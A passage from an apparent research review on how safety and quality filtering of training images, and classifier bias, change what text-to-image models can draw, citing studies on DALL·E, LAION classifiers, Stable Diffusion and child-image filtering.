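The evidence does not support the claim that a model will draw boxing badly or violently if "boxing" lies near "assault" in the encoder.

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned only the cross-attention layers, which belong to the image generator, and nudity from the country prompts fell from 74% to under 2%. The text encoder was unchanged. It may have contributed to the association, but the generator could be trained to produce far less nudity from the same text vectors.

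Changing the starting noise can also make a large difference. *Controlling Latent Diffusion Using Latent CLIP* describes a method that adjusts the noise to steer pictures away from nudity. In the SDXL-Turbo experiment, this method reduced the rate of explicit pictures to 10% without changing the prompts.

Park and colleagues' geometric tests also use a single pooled vector for each phrase, whereas Stable Diffusion's cross-attention uses a separate vector for each token. Most of the test phrases were only one or two words long. "Bleeding" is ambiguous alone, but much less so in a prompt that also mentions a nurse and a bandage, provided that the encoder uses the context well.

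Closeness between harmful and harmless meanings in a text encoder is best seen as a source of risk, since it does no harm while a model simply draws what the prompt describes. Words like "dog" and "canine" are close because they mean nearly the same thing. But if a safety method treats everything in a region as unsafe, the model may avoid drawing harmless things that fall within it. To show this, researchers would need to generate images from the same harmless prompts with and without the method, using the same starting noise, and compare them.

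### Whether exposure to unsafe data helps

Filtering the training data more strictly to keep harmless meanings away from unsafe ones could make the two harder to separate, because a model needs examples of both to learn the difference. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in language models.

The first experiment used a toy model that had to represent 12 features in only four dimensions, so features had to share directions. A feature's entanglement is its highest absolute cosine similarity to any other feature. Entanglement was high when a feature was rare in the training data, and it fell towards the average for the other features as more examples were added. By analogy, a model that has read very little toxic text might represent toxicity along the same directions as unrelated ideas, so removing toxicity would also damage its representations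 of those ideas.

Li and colleagues then trained versions of Olmo-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. Every version received the same amount of clean text from C4, a filtered web collection, plus text from the forum 4chan, which made up between 0% and 25% of the total. They then trained linear classifiers on the models' internal activity to separate toxic statements from harmless ones. Average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher in the model with the most 4chan text, but the gain was larger in the best-performing parts of the network. This is consistent with the toy model, though the researchers did not measure entanglement itself in Olmo-1B.

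The practical effect was larger. They steered the models away from toxicity by shifting some of their internal activity as they wrote. They scored the toxicity of the output from 0 to 100, and used prediction error on ordinary web text to check for wider damage:

| Model and steering | Toxicity | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data, no steering | 41.4 | 2.60 |
| Clean data, weak steering | 36.3 | 2.63 |
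| Clean data, strong steering | 19.8 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic data, no steering | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic data, weak steering | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| 10% toxic data, strong steering | 2.6 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, it became less toxic than the clean model did with strong steering, and it lost much less general ability. The benefit peaked at 10% 4chan text, and with more than that the steered models became more toxic again. However, prediction error is an average, so it does not show whether steering damaged harmless writing close to the target, such as neutral discussion of minority groups.

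Filtering the training pictures leaves a frozen text encoder unchanged, so in image models this argument could apply only to the generator's own internal representations, or to an encoder whose original training data had been filtered. Exposure to unsafe material is also not enough by itself. CLIP learned from web data that included plenty of it, yet a simple boundary in its text space still misclassified more than a quarter of the safety-adjacent phrases.

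T5 offers a rough comparison because it learned from C4, the same filtered text that Li and colleagues used as their clean data. When Park and colleagues removed the unsafe subspace from T5, its embeddings changed more overall than CLIP's did. This fits the exposure argument, but T5 also differs from CLIP in its design and training task, and either difference could explain the result. A proper test would be to train two otherwise identical encoders, one with unsafe data and one without, and compare how well each separates surgery from gore.

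## Which harmless images the dataset filters remove

A dataset filter classifies images much as Park and colleagues' classifier classified phrases, and it removes every harmless image that it misclassifies as harmful from the training data.

### How developers build a filter and set its threshold

According to OpenAI, its researchers began filtering DALL·E 2's training images by writing one specification for graphic violence and another for sexual content. They gathered a few hundred examples and counterexamples of each and trained classifiers on them. They then improved the classifiers through active learning, in which people label the images most likely to expose a classifier's mistakes.

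To reduce false positives, the researchers set each classifier to flag almost anything suspicious and had people label the flagged pictures. Most were harmless, so the classifier received many examples of harmless things that look unsafe. To find unsafe pictures the classifier missed, they trained hundreds of versions of it on different parts of the labeled data and noted which unsafe examples they tended to miss. They then searched the full collection for similar pictures and had people label those too.

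A classifier scores each picture, and the developer removes those that score above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more unsafe pictures but also more harmless ones. OpenAI prioritized catching unsafe pictures over keeping harmless ones, and LAION, the nonprofit that compiled LAION-400M, made a similar choice when it tagged the dataset's unsafe pictures. A note in *Multimodal datasets* describes the tag as "reducing false negatives at the cost of more false positives".

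Suppose a collection has 8 million pictures, of which 1.2% are unsafe, and a filter catches 95% of the unsafe ones but also wrongly flags 4% of the harmless ones. The filter would flag about 316,000 harmless pictures and about 91,000 unsafe ones.

| | Unsafe | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| In the collection | 96,000 | 7,904,000 |
| Removed | 91,200 | 316,160 |
| Kept | 4,800 | 7,587,840 |

The filter removes about 407,000 pictures (5% of the collection), and only 22% of them are unsafe. A higher threshold might cut the false-positive rate to 1% and recall to 80%. The filter would then remove about 79,000 harmless pictures instead of 316,000, but it would leave 19,200 unsafe ones in the collection instead of 4,800.

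Real detectors can do worse on both counts. *DiffusionDB* (2022), a collection of pictures that people made with Stable Diffusion, reports that only 31.5% of the pictures its image detector flagged were unsafe. After a correction for how the test pictures were sampled, the detector caught 30% of the unsafe pictures. Creţu and colleagues also found that current detectors can't remove every picture of a child from a dataset.

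Better labels can help a classifier flag fewer safe pictures while still catching nearly as many unsafe ones. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes a classifier that checks finished pictures for sexual content. OpenAI first labeled the training pictures by whether their prompts looked unsafe, although such prompts can produce safe pictures. On one test set, this version caught 88.9% of unsafe pictures and wrongly flagged 22.3% of safe ones. OpenAI then adjusted the training settings and corrected the labels with a tool that examined the pictures themselves. The new version caught 87.4% of unsafe pictures and wrongly flagged 9.6% of safe ones.

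### What OpenAI's filters removed

To test its filters, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier text-to-image model, with the same settings, one on the full dataset and one on the filtered version. As intended, the filtered model produced less explicit and graphic material when prompted for it. But filtering also changed the results for the harmless prompt "a ceo", from more men than women to almost exclusively men.

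OpenAI suggested two causes, and both could apply. The original data may have shown women in sexualized contexts more often than men, in which case even a perfectly accurate filter would remove more pictures of women. The classifiers may also have been biased, wrongly flagging more harmless pictures of women than of men.

The researchers then counted keywords in the captions before and after filtering. The filters used only the images, so the captions gave a separate check on what had been removed. The frequency of "woman" fell by 14% and that of "man" by 6%. The filters removed roughly 5% of the whole dataset, so images captioned with either word were more likely than average to be removed.

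OpenAI acknowledged that most of the removed pictures did not violate its content policy. But it did not give that breakdown for pictures of women, so the 14% includes both correct and mistaken removals in unknown proportions.

The difference in keyword counts alone seems too small to explain the CEO result. If "woman" and "man" had been equally common before filtering, the share for "woman" would have fallen only from 50% to 86/(86 + 94), or about 48%. Perhaps the filters removed a much larger share of women in business settings, or perhaps the model exaggerated a small imbalance. OpenAI did not publish caption counts for "ceo", which would help decide between these explanations.

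### Restoring the proportions

To compensate, OpenAI gave more weight in training to the kinds of images that the filters had removed disproportionately. In its example, a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. The remaining images are two-thirds cats and one-third dogs, so counting each dog image twice during training restores the balance.

Real collections have too many categories for anyone to list. OpenAI therefore trained another classifier to guess whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, using equally large samples of both. Each picture that had survived the filters then received this weight:

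weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

If the classifier gives a picture a probability of 0.8 of coming from the unfiltered dataset, its weight is 0.8/0.2, or 4.

Because the samples are equally large, Bayes' rule implies that the ratio equals the picture's frequency in the unfiltered data divided by its frequency in the filtered data. For dogs that is 1/2 ÷ 1/3 = 1.5, and for cats it is 1/2 ÷ 2/3 = 0.75. A dog therefore counts twice as much as a cat, as in the simpler calculation. Multiplying the filtered shares by these weights restores the original proportions, with 1/3 × 1.5 = 1/2 for dogs and 2/3 × 0.75 = 1/2 for cats.

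The method requires a fairly crude classifier. A perfect one would learn the filters' rule, which all the remaining pictures passed. It would therefore give them all the same weight, and nothing would change. OpenAI used a simple linear classifier on top of a small CLIP model, which could recognize broad categories without reproducing the filters' decisions.

After OpenAI fine-tuned the filtered GLIDE model with these weights, it behaved much more like the unfiltered model on the examples of bias that the researchers had found. The weighted keyword counts also improved, although OpenAI's post reports them inconsistently. It first lists the reductions before reweighting as 14% for "woman" and 6% for "man", but later reverses those two figures and lists the reductions after reweighting as 1% for "man" and −1% for "woman". The later passage probably swaps the two words, in which case the reduction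 for "woman" shrank from 14% to 1%, and "man" went from a 6% reduction to a 1% increase. In either case, both words ended up within about 1% of their original frequency.

Reweighting can correct a shift in proportions, but if a filter removed every picture of breastfeeding, there would be none left to give more weight. The method also restores the biases of the original data, so the prompt "a ceo" would again produce mostly men. It gives the highest weights to the surviving pictures that most resemble the removed ones, so any unsafe pictures the filters missed could also count for more.

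For DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualization and hateful imagery, according to the system card. OpenAI says this enlarged the training set and reduced the model's bias against generating women, but it gives no figures.

An early version of DALL·E 3 sometimes produced suggestive pictures from harmless prompts, including one about a picnic in a park. OpenAI noticed this particularly in pictures of women. It does not say whether the looser filters contributed. It addressed the problem with safeguards that act during or after image generation.

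### Whose pictures the classifiers misjudge

OpenAI suspected its classifiers of bias but did not publish their error rates for women and men. Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, measured those rates for three other classifiers (NSFW stands for "not safe for work"):

- A conventional image-recognition network that sorts pictures into five categories, including pornography.
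- LAION's classifier, a small network that works on CLIP's picture embeddings. LAION trained it on about 242,000 pictures and offered it to people using LAION-5B, a collection of more than 5 billion captioned pictures.
- Stable Diffusion 1.5's safety checker, which compares a picture's CLIP embedding with those of 17 undisclosed unsafe concepts.

The researchers ran the classifiers on more than 22,000 pictures of people from COCO and Google's Conceptual Captions, another captioned collection. They treated all the pictures as safe, so every flag counted as a false positive. The false-positive rates were as follows:

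| Classifier | Conceptual Captions: women | Conceptual Captions: men | COCO: women | COCO: men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional network | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| LAION's classifier | 18.5% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| Stable Diffusion's checker | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

Many of the flagged pictures of women showed them playing sports, eating or posing for a camera. LAION's classifier flagged only one of 11,685 pictures without people, so it had no general tendency to flag harmless pictures.

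Leu and colleagues also covered random parts of the pictures to see which affected the scores of the two CLIP-based classifiers. LAION's classifier relied heavily on women's faces. In one picture, it relied on a woman's face even though the man beside her was wearing much less, so bare skin alone can't explain the result.

LAION's classifier may have inherited CLIP's tendency to link women with sexual descriptions, which Wolfe and colleagues measured. But Stable Diffusion's checker also uses CLIP and treated women and men almost equally on COCO, so the examples LAION used to train its classifier probably matter too.

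The gap for Conceptual Captions may overstate the bias. Google collected those pictures with few restrictions, and Leu and colleagues did not match the women and men for clothing or pose. If the pictures of women were more revealing on average, that would explain part of the gap. The researchers also had no suitable set of unsafe pictures for measuring recall, so they could not tell whether LAION's classifier made up for its mistakes by catching more unsafe material.

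The results for children are less clear. Stable Diffusion's checker flagged 9.1% of pictures of children under 15, its highest rate for any age group. LAION's classifier flagged only 1.2% of them, but 12.3% of pictures of people aged 15 to 29. (These rates come from the paper's table. The text reverses which classifier flagged children most.) Many of the flagged children were babies, undressed or wearing only diapers, which suggests exposed skin played a part.

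Stable Diffusion's checker also flagged pictures of sausages, bananas and donuts. Leu and colleagues suspect that some of its 17 concepts represent similar shapes.

The effect on a dataset depends on its contents. If a developer used LAION's classifier to filter equal numbers of harmless pictures of women and men, women's share would fall from 50% to 45% at the error rates from Conceptual Captions, but only to 49% at the rates from COCO. These are averages, and the share could fall much further for particular activities or settings.

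LAION did not use the classifier to remove pictures from LAION-5B. *LAION-5B* (2022) warned that automated filters are likely to miss some harmful pictures and remove some harmless ones. But NVIDIA's *NSFW Classifier* documentation describes a dataset-cleaning tool that appears to be the same classifier or a closely related one.

In these cases, the harm association is in the classifier, which labels harmless pictures of women or donuts as unsafe. An image generator trained on the remaining pictures is affected only by the missing ones, which cause losses or shifts in what it generates.

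People sometimes disagree about whether a removal was a mistake. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) tested three classifiers on artworks and counted every flag as a false positive. The classifiers flagged contemporary censored art significantly more often than nudes from WikiArt, an online art encyclopedia. Some difference was to be expected, since the contemporary works were selected because they had already been censored. A developer who wanted to exclude all nudity would count many of these flags as correct.

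Aubin and colleagues found the same gray area when they filtered MONET, their open training set, with three detectors that together removed 1.19 million pictures. The removed pictures that scored just above one detector's threshold were mostly mildly unsafe or safe, and the nudity in them was typically in sculptures and paintings. The filters did not remove everything close to nudity. One picture that stayed in the dataset was captioned "A baby nurses while dad and brother look on."

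### Quality filters are a separate cause

Developers also filter for quality, removing pictures that are small or unattractive, or that don't match their captions. These filters can remove some of the same concepts as safety filters, and they often remove far more pictures.

To build MONET, Aubin and colleagues began with about 2.8 billion pictures from two web collections. They dropped those with low resolution or a low score for visual appeal, which left roughly 91 million, or 3% of the original pictures. After adding pictures from other sources and removing some duplicates, they had 121.1 million. Safety filtering then removed about 2.5 million, or 2% of those. If a model trained on MONET drew some harmless concept badly, the quality filters would be at least as plausible a cause as the safety filters.

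In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) examined a program that LAION created to predict how attractive a picture would look to people. Developers often use a score of 6.5 as the threshold for high quality. Pictures above that score had captions mentioning women more often than expected, and captions mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people less often. OpenAI's safety filters, by contrast, made pictures of women less common.

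The program also gave low scores to painted nudes. Only 3 of the 1,923 nude paintings from WikiArt reached 6.5, compared with 693 of 14,112 portraits. A developer who kept only pictures scoring at least 6.5 would lose almost all the nudes, even without a safety filter. A cut-off of 5.0 would keep more than half the nudes, since their median score was 5.45.

Filters that compare pictures with captions have their own biases. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong and colleagues (2024) studied a common filter of this type on web data from DataComp, a benchmark for methods of selecting training data. The filter keeps the picture-caption pairs that CLIP scores as the closest matches. Pictures of men outnumbered pictures of women by 42.1% before filtering and by 63.9% afterwards, so pictures of women passed at about 87% of the rate for pictures of men.

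DataComp had already applied its safety filter to the data, so the extra loss must have come from the CLIP filter. Exclusion rates also varied by age within each gender and were higher for older women and younger men.

These biases can distort a comparison between models. If researchers compared a model trained on raw web data with one trained on fully processed data, they might blame the safety filter for changes that the quality filters had caused. OpenAI's GLIDE experiment avoided this problem because its two datasets differed only in safety filtering.

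### What developers disclose

Developers disclosed much less about the filters behind their commercial models in 2025 and 2026 than OpenAI did in 2022. OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 mentions "rigorous filtering" and safety classifiers that help keep out harmful or sensitive material, but it gives no threshold, share of pictures removed or false-positive rate.

Black Forest Labs, which develops the FLUX image models, has been more specific about what it filters out. In February 2026, the company said it removed several categories of nude and pornographic material, along with known images of child sexual abuse. It did not list violence among the categories filtered at that stage. Black Forest Labs' *Training Data Disclosure* (2026), revised in June, refers more broadly to "harmful and illegal content", which could include violence. The filters may have removed some images of boxing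 matches or surgery, depending on what that phrase covers.

Black Forest Labs reported in an August 2026 summary that FLUX 3 was trained on more than a billion images and that its sources included "safety-filtered" datasets. At that scale, a false-positive rate of 1% would remove about 10 million harmless images. The classifier audits suggest that some concepts would lose more harmless images than others.

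Google's descriptions are similarly general. The *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* refers readers to the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, which covers the underlying model. That card at least lists safety filtering and quality filtering separately, and it says Google filters pornographic and violent content "on a case-by-case basis". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* page also refers readers to another model's card for information about data processing.

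According to Runway's *Our Approach to Child Safety*, the company uses hash matching (which recognizes copies of known images), child safety classifiers and moderation by language models to keep sexual content out of its training data. Taylor and colleagues quote Stability AI's model card for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large as an example of vagueness, since it mentions only "filtered publicly available data" and synthetic data. They suggest that developers may have become more secretive because of growing scrutiny of their training data.

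Open projects disclose more about their filtering. Aubin and colleagues report how many pictures each stage removed and publish one detector's score for every picture in the final dataset. Other developers can use those scores to filter more strictly, but not to recover harmless pictures that were already removed. In their final safety check, the team looked only for unsafe pictures that the filters had missed and did not estimate how many of the removed pictures were harmless or what the harmless ones showed.

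A basic check for such losses would take little time. OpenAI compared caption keywords before and after filtering in only a few minutes on its computing cluster, even with hundreds of millions of pictures. A developer could publish the same counts for words such as "mother", "playground", "boxing" and "surgery" without releasing any of the removed pictures.

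## How models trained on filtered images draw harmless concepts

Caption counts can show which pictures a filter removed, but not how much their absence changes the model. Measuring that requires training models that differ only in their training pictures, as OpenAI did with GLIDE. Two later teams did the same, and their results seem to conflict. Friedrich and colleagues removed unsafe pictures and found no measurable loss of quality. Creţu and colleagues removed pictures of children and found that the model drew some harmless concepts less well.

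### Removing the unsafe 1%

Friedrich and colleagues began with 7.94 million captioned pictures. The LlavaGuard classifier flagged about 96,000 as unsafe. Weapons and drugs accounted for 37.5% of the flagged pictures, nudity for 27.9%, violence for 14.3% and sexual content for 13.7%.

The researchers trained one model on the whole collection and another without the flagged pictures. For two more models, they added copies of the flagged pictures, which raised the unsafe share to 5% and 9.6%. They trained three others on smaller collections. Every model had the same design, random seed and number of training steps.

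Each model then drew 30,000 pictures from COCO captions. These are the results for the four models with the full collection:

| Unsafe share of training pictures | FID (lower is better) | CLIPScore (higher is better) | ImageReward (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 28.1 | 0.261 | −1.226 |
| 1.2% | 27.9 | 0.260 | −1.191 |
| 5% | 28.0 | 0.261 | −1.189 |
| 9.6% | 27.7 | 0.260 | −1.214 |

The CLIPScores appear to be cosine similarities without the usual multiplication by 2.5. The fully filtered model has the worst FID and ImageReward of the four, but the differences are tiny, and neither score improves steadily as the share of unsafe training images rises.

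Filtering somewhat reduced unsafe content. On 9,000 prompts meant to produce unsafe pictures, LlavaGuard flagged 18.3% of the filtered model's pictures and 22.8% of the unfiltered model's. On 1,000 safe prompts, it flagged 12 pictures from the filtered model and 9 from the unfiltered one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The effect also varied by category. Across all the test prompts, filtering cut the share of pictures flagged for nudity from 4.5% to 2.7%, but the share flagged for violence only from 5.5% to 5.0%. A model that still draws violence almost as often can probably still draw a boxing match, but Friedrich and colleagues did not test boxing or any other harmless concept individually.

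### What the quality scores could have missed

The standard scores can change little even when the training data changes a lot. One of the smaller models was trained on only 100,000 randomly chosen pictures, with the same 1.2% unsafe share. Its FID was 26.5, slightly better than the 27.9 of the model trained on all 7.94 million pictures, and its CLIPScore was 0.256, compared with 0.260.

A less common measure, which compares pictures using features from an image-recognition network called DINO, roughly doubled on the safety test prompts, from 36.4 to 71.1. The researchers interpret this as a loss of variety. If FID and CLIPScore barely change when almost 99% of the pictures are removed, they can't show that a model can still draw every harmless concept after 1% are removed.

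The average CLIPScore would barely change if a model got worse at drawing a single concept. If 30 of the 30,000 prompts mentioned a playground and their scores fell from 0.26 to 0.15, the average would fall by only 0.00011. Friedrich and colleagues report scores to three decimal places, so rounding would usually hide a change this small.

A small drop in the average score would also be hard to distinguish from chance. If the scores of individual pictures had a standard deviation of 0.03, the average of 30,000 would have a standard error of 0.03/√30,000, or about 0.00017. Lowering the average by even 0.001 would take a drop of about 0.11 on each of about 270 prompts. If the COCO captions never mention surgery or breastfeeding, the average doesn't measure how well the model draws them.

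Another difficulty is that other image generators produced all of the training pictures. Most came from FLUX models and the rest from Midjourney. Black Forest Labs filters FLUX's training data, so any harmless concept that FLUX had already lost would be missing from both the filtered and the unfiltered collection. The experiment may therefore measure only the additional effect of a second filter. The team did train a model on 1.5 million real web pictures, but only after removing the unsafe ones, so there is no unfiltered model to compare it with. Friedrich works at Black Forest Labs, which also supplied some of the computing power.

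In one experiment, the researchers used a stricter filter, keeping only pictures that all four of their safety classifiers considered safe. This removed another 14.7% of the pictures that LlavaGuard had passed, mostly because of a single classifier. Only 1.0% of the pictures were flagged by at least two of the three additional classifiers, so many of the extra pictures removed were probably harmless. The model trained on the remaining pictures would have been a harder test of whether false positives damage neighboring concepts, but the published quality scores do not cover it.

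### Changing the text encoder

Friedrich and colleagues also repeated the comparison with different text encoders. They replaced T5-Gemma first with CLIP and then with Safe-CLIP, a version of CLIP that its developers had trained further to weaken unsafe meanings. The table shows the share of pictures that LlavaGuard flagged, across safe and unsafe prompts together:

| Text encoder | Unfiltered pictures | Filtered pictures |
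|---|---|---|
| T5-Gemma | 20.6% | 16.6% |
| CLIP | 18.5% | 14.7% |
| Safe-CLIP | 13.0% | 9.6% |

Filtering reduced the rate by about the same amount with each encoder. This suggests that filtering affected the rate mainly by changing what the image generator learned.

The researchers consider the CLIP and Safe-CLIP models almost identical in quality. FID and ImageReward support this, but CLIPScore fell from 0.258 to 0.252 with filtered pictures and from 0.260 to 0.253 with unfiltered ones. These drops are small but several times larger than any that filtering caused. A drop of 0.006 could mean that every picture matched its prompt slightly less well, or that scores for about 5% of prompts fell as much as those for the playground prompts in the example above.

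The team also tried to remove a single "unsafe" direction from T5-Gemma's vectors while the model was running, but the rate of unsafe pictures did not fall. This fits Park and colleagues' finding that unsafe meanings are spread over many directions.

### Removing pictures of children

Creţu and colleagues used two collections of real web pictures. CC3M had 2.3 million pictures of all kinds, and LAION-Face had 34.3 million in which software had detected a human face. For each collection, they trained one model on all the pictures and another on the pictures left after filtering out those showing children.

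Their main filter combined a model that answers questions about pictures with a long list of words referring to children, and it flagged any picture that either one associated with a child. This removed 27.2% of CC3M and 26.7% of LAION-Face. Based on the researchers' estimates of how common children were and how many the filter caught, about three-quarters of the pictures removed from CC3M and about 60% of those removed from LAION-Face contained no child.

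The filtered and unfiltered models started from the same weights and used the same training settings. They also shared a frozen CLIP text encoder, so the word "mother" produced the same vectors in both. Any difference in how they drew mothers must therefore come from the image generator.

The researchers gave each model the one-word prompts "woman", "mother" and "playground", 50 times each, with matching starting noise. At least three people rated, on a seven-point scale, how confident they were that each picture showed the concept. For the "woman" and "mother" pictures, they also estimated the age of the oldest person and judged whether the picture was a photograph of a person or something stylized, such as a painting or a doll.

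Creţu and colleagues then trained models with a second filter for each collection, which wrongly flagged fewer pictures but missed slightly more children. This table shows the change from the unfiltered model, with results that were not statistically significant in parentheses:

| Change after filtering | CC3M, main filter | CC3M, fewer false positives | LAION-Face, main filter | LAION-Face, fewer false positives |
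|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence that "playground" shows a playground | (−0.35 points) | −0.92 points | −2.28 points | −1.78 points |
| Age of "mother" | +12.5 years | +13.6 years | +8.8 years | (+2.9 years) |
| Age of "woman" | (−6.3 years) | (−4.2 years) | (+2.8 years) | (−0.7 years) |
| Odds that "mother" is stylized | (× 2.4) | × 3.6 | × 3.7 | × 3.4 |
| Odds that "woman" is stylized | (× 0.9) | (× 0.9) | × 2.2 | (× 0.6) |

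The confidence and age figures come from regressions that adjust for the raters' judgments of each picture's style and quality, so the drop for playgrounds is not simply due to uglier pictures.

### Playgrounds, mothers and women

The clearest loss was in how the LAION-Face models drew playgrounds. With the main filter, raters went from leaning towards "this is a playground" to leaning against it. Creţu and colleagues suspect that the filter removed most of LAION-Face's playgrounds, because every picture in that collection has a face, and the faces in playgrounds usually belong to children. More than half of CC3M's pictures contain no people, so more of its playgrounds would have survived. The researchers did not test this explanation directly by counting the playgrounds in either collection.

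The mothers looked older after filtering in both collections, probably because younger mothers more often appear with their children. The paper's introduction suggests that the prompt "woman" also produced fewer young women, but the detailed results show no significant change in age for that prompt.

Raters did not become less confident that the pictures for "woman" or "mother" showed an adult woman, and for "mother" in CC3M they became more confident. Creţu and colleagues suggest that mothers are easier to learn when fewer children appear beside them. Raters may also have found it easier to tell that an older-looking woman was over 18. In either case, a test that measured only whether the model could still draw mothers would have recorded an improvement.

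Stylized pictures became more common mainly in the LAION-Face models, where their probability rose from roughly 22% to 50% for "mother" and from about 30% to 48% for "woman". The researchers take this as a sign that the models had more trouble producing realistic photographs. The filter may also have removed photographs more often than paintings, which would have changed the mix of styles the models learned.

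The team also noticed informally that the filtered models seemed to draw more mothers with head coverings. They did not measure this, but few people would think to test for it in advance.

### What a more accurate filter changed

False positives do not seem to be the main cause of the damage, because the second filter did not reduce it everywhere. With that filter, mothers in the LAION-Face models no longer looked significantly older and women were no longer significantly more stylized, but playgrounds remained badly affected. This would be expected if the playground pictures really did contain children and the filter had correctly removed those pictures.

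In CC3M, the more accurate filter appeared to make things worse. Playgrounds showed a significant loss that they had not shown with the main filter, and mothers became significantly more stylized. However, the two filters may not differ in their effect on mothers. The odds of a stylized mother rose by a factor of 2.4 with the main filter and 3.6 with the more accurate one, but both estimates are very uncertain.

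The study included 28 comparisons of this kind, including those for confidence in "woman" and "mother". At the usual 5% threshold, one or two would probably look significant by chance even if filtering had no effect. The loss of playgrounds in LAION-Face and the shift toward older mothers in CC3M are much too strong for chance to explain. The shift toward more stylized women in LAION-Face only just passed the threshold.

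Each filtered result also comes from a single trained model. Another training run might have produced somewhat different pictures of playgrounds, and asking more people to rate the same pictures would not reveal that. Some of the inconsistency between the filters may come from differences between training runs.

### Why both studies can be right

Creţu and colleagues also calculated an average quality score, CMMD. Like FID, it measures the distance between generated pictures and real ones, and lower is better. They used four sets of captions and pictures, two from COCO and two from CC3M, with one of each pair limited to pictures with faces:

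| Test set | CC3M, unfiltered | CC3M, filtered | LAION-Face, unfiltered | LAION-Face, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 1.572 | 1.587 | 1.474 | 1.488 |
| COCO, faces only | 1.809 | 1.859 | 1.636 | 1.631 |
| CC3M | 1.183 | 1.221 | 1.199 | 1.190 |
| CC3M, faces only | 1.395 | 1.466 | 1.210 | 1.206 |

The LAION-Face model had largely stopped drawing playgrounds, yet none of its average scores changed significantly, and three of the four improved slightly. The only two significant score changes were in the CC3M model, where the same filter had no significant effect on playgrounds. A developer relying on the average scores would have missed the damage to playgrounds and suspected the wrong model.

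Friedrich and colleagues concluded that filtering was harmless because average quality did not suffer. The same test on Creţu and colleagues' LAION-Face models would probably have made filtering children look harmless too, so Friedrich and colleagues' result doesn't rule out damage to particular concepts.

Friedrich and colleagues also removed a much smaller share of their pictures (1.2%) than Creţu and colleagues did (about 27%), so the two filters probably did different amounts of damage.

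A filter that removes a small share of all pictures can still remove a large share of the pictures of one concept. Suppose the 7.94 million pictures included 2,000 of boxing, and the filter removed 1,500 of them as violent. That would be three-quarters of the boxing pictures, but less than 2% of the 96,000 pictures the filter removed.

Friedrich and colleagues released their models and safety labels for research use, so researchers could settle much of this without training anything new. They could prompt the filtered and unfiltered models for boxing, surgery and breastfeeding with the same starting noise, and ask people to rate the results. They could also use the labels to count how many pictures of each concept the filter had removed.

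### When prompts don't match captions

Comparing the training data with the generated pictures can give a misleading measure of a filter's effects. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2024), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, found that much of a model's apparent exaggeration of imbalances in its training data comes from a mismatch between captions and prompts. A model would seem to exaggerate an imbalance, for example, if 25% of the engineers in its training data were women but only 10% of the engineers it generated were.

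They measured it for 62 occupations in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 with this formula, where both shares are percentages:

amplification = |women's share of generated pictures − 50| − |women's share of training pictures − 50|

For the engineers, the amplification is |10 − 50| − |25 − 50| = 40 − 25, or 15 percentage points. But people who write captions tend to mention gender when it is unusual for the job. For example, captions mentioned gender for 68% of the pictures of female mechanics, compared with 30% for male mechanics. A prompt such as "a photo of the face of an engineer" has no gender word, so the fairest comparison is with captions that have none either. Only 10% of the engineers with such captions were women, so that comparison shows no amplification.

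Across all the occupations, Stable Diffusion 1.4 at first seemed to amplify bias by 12.57 points. Limiting the comparison to captions without gender words reduced this to 8.66 points. Further limiting it to the captions most similar to the prompts reduced it to 4.35. When the researchers used the training captions as prompts, the amplification was only 0.68 points.

Apart from the difference in gender words, captions with the word "president" often referred to the head of a company or association, while the prompt usually produced images of a head of state.

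Filtering could have led OpenAI's model to draw almost exclusively male CEOs even though the number of captions containing "woman" fell by only 14%. The model's response to the prompt "a ceo" probably depends most on pictures whose captions mention a CEO but no gender, and the count of "woman" leaves those pictures out. If few of them showed women before filtering, and the filter removed many of those few, the model's images of CEOs could have changed a great deal.

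The mismatch is less of a problem for Creţu and colleagues, who compared two models on the same prompts instead of comparing a model with its data. Their results may still depend on how the prompts were worded. Seshadri and colleagues found that "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced women 9.4% of the time, while "A photo of an attorney at work" produced them 65.1% of the time. A model that fails on the single word "playground" might do better with a prompt that mentions swings and a slide.

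### Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1

Stability AI tried both a strict and a loose filter on a commercial scale in late 2022. For Stable Diffusion 2.0, it used LAION's classifier, which estimates the probability that a picture is unsafe. The company kept only pictures that scored below about 0.1, so it excluded many that were probably harmless.

According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), the new data improved buildings, interiors, wildlife and landscapes. But the filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", and users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. The filter may have affected pictures of women most. Leu and colleagues found that LAION's classifier wrongly flagged pictures of women far more often than those of men, although they may not have used the same threshold as Stability AI.

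Stability AI released version 2.1 a few weeks later with a looser filter. According to the model description on Microsoft's *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1* catalog page, the company trained version 2.0 for another 55,000 steps with the threshold still at 0.1, and then for 155,000 steps with the threshold at 0.98. At 0.98, the filter removes only pictures that the classifier rates as almost certainly unsafe. Stability AI reported better anatomy and hands and a wider range of art styles.

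This fits the idea of loss, because more pictures of people seem to have helped.

It is still much weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, because version 2.1 had 210,000 more training steps as well as a looser filter, and the extra training alone could have improved hands and faces. Version 2.0 had also replaced version 1's text encoder, so some old prompts may have stopped working for that reason. Stability AI's announcement included examples of the improvement, but no measurements that would separate these causes.

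### The distorted bodies of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium

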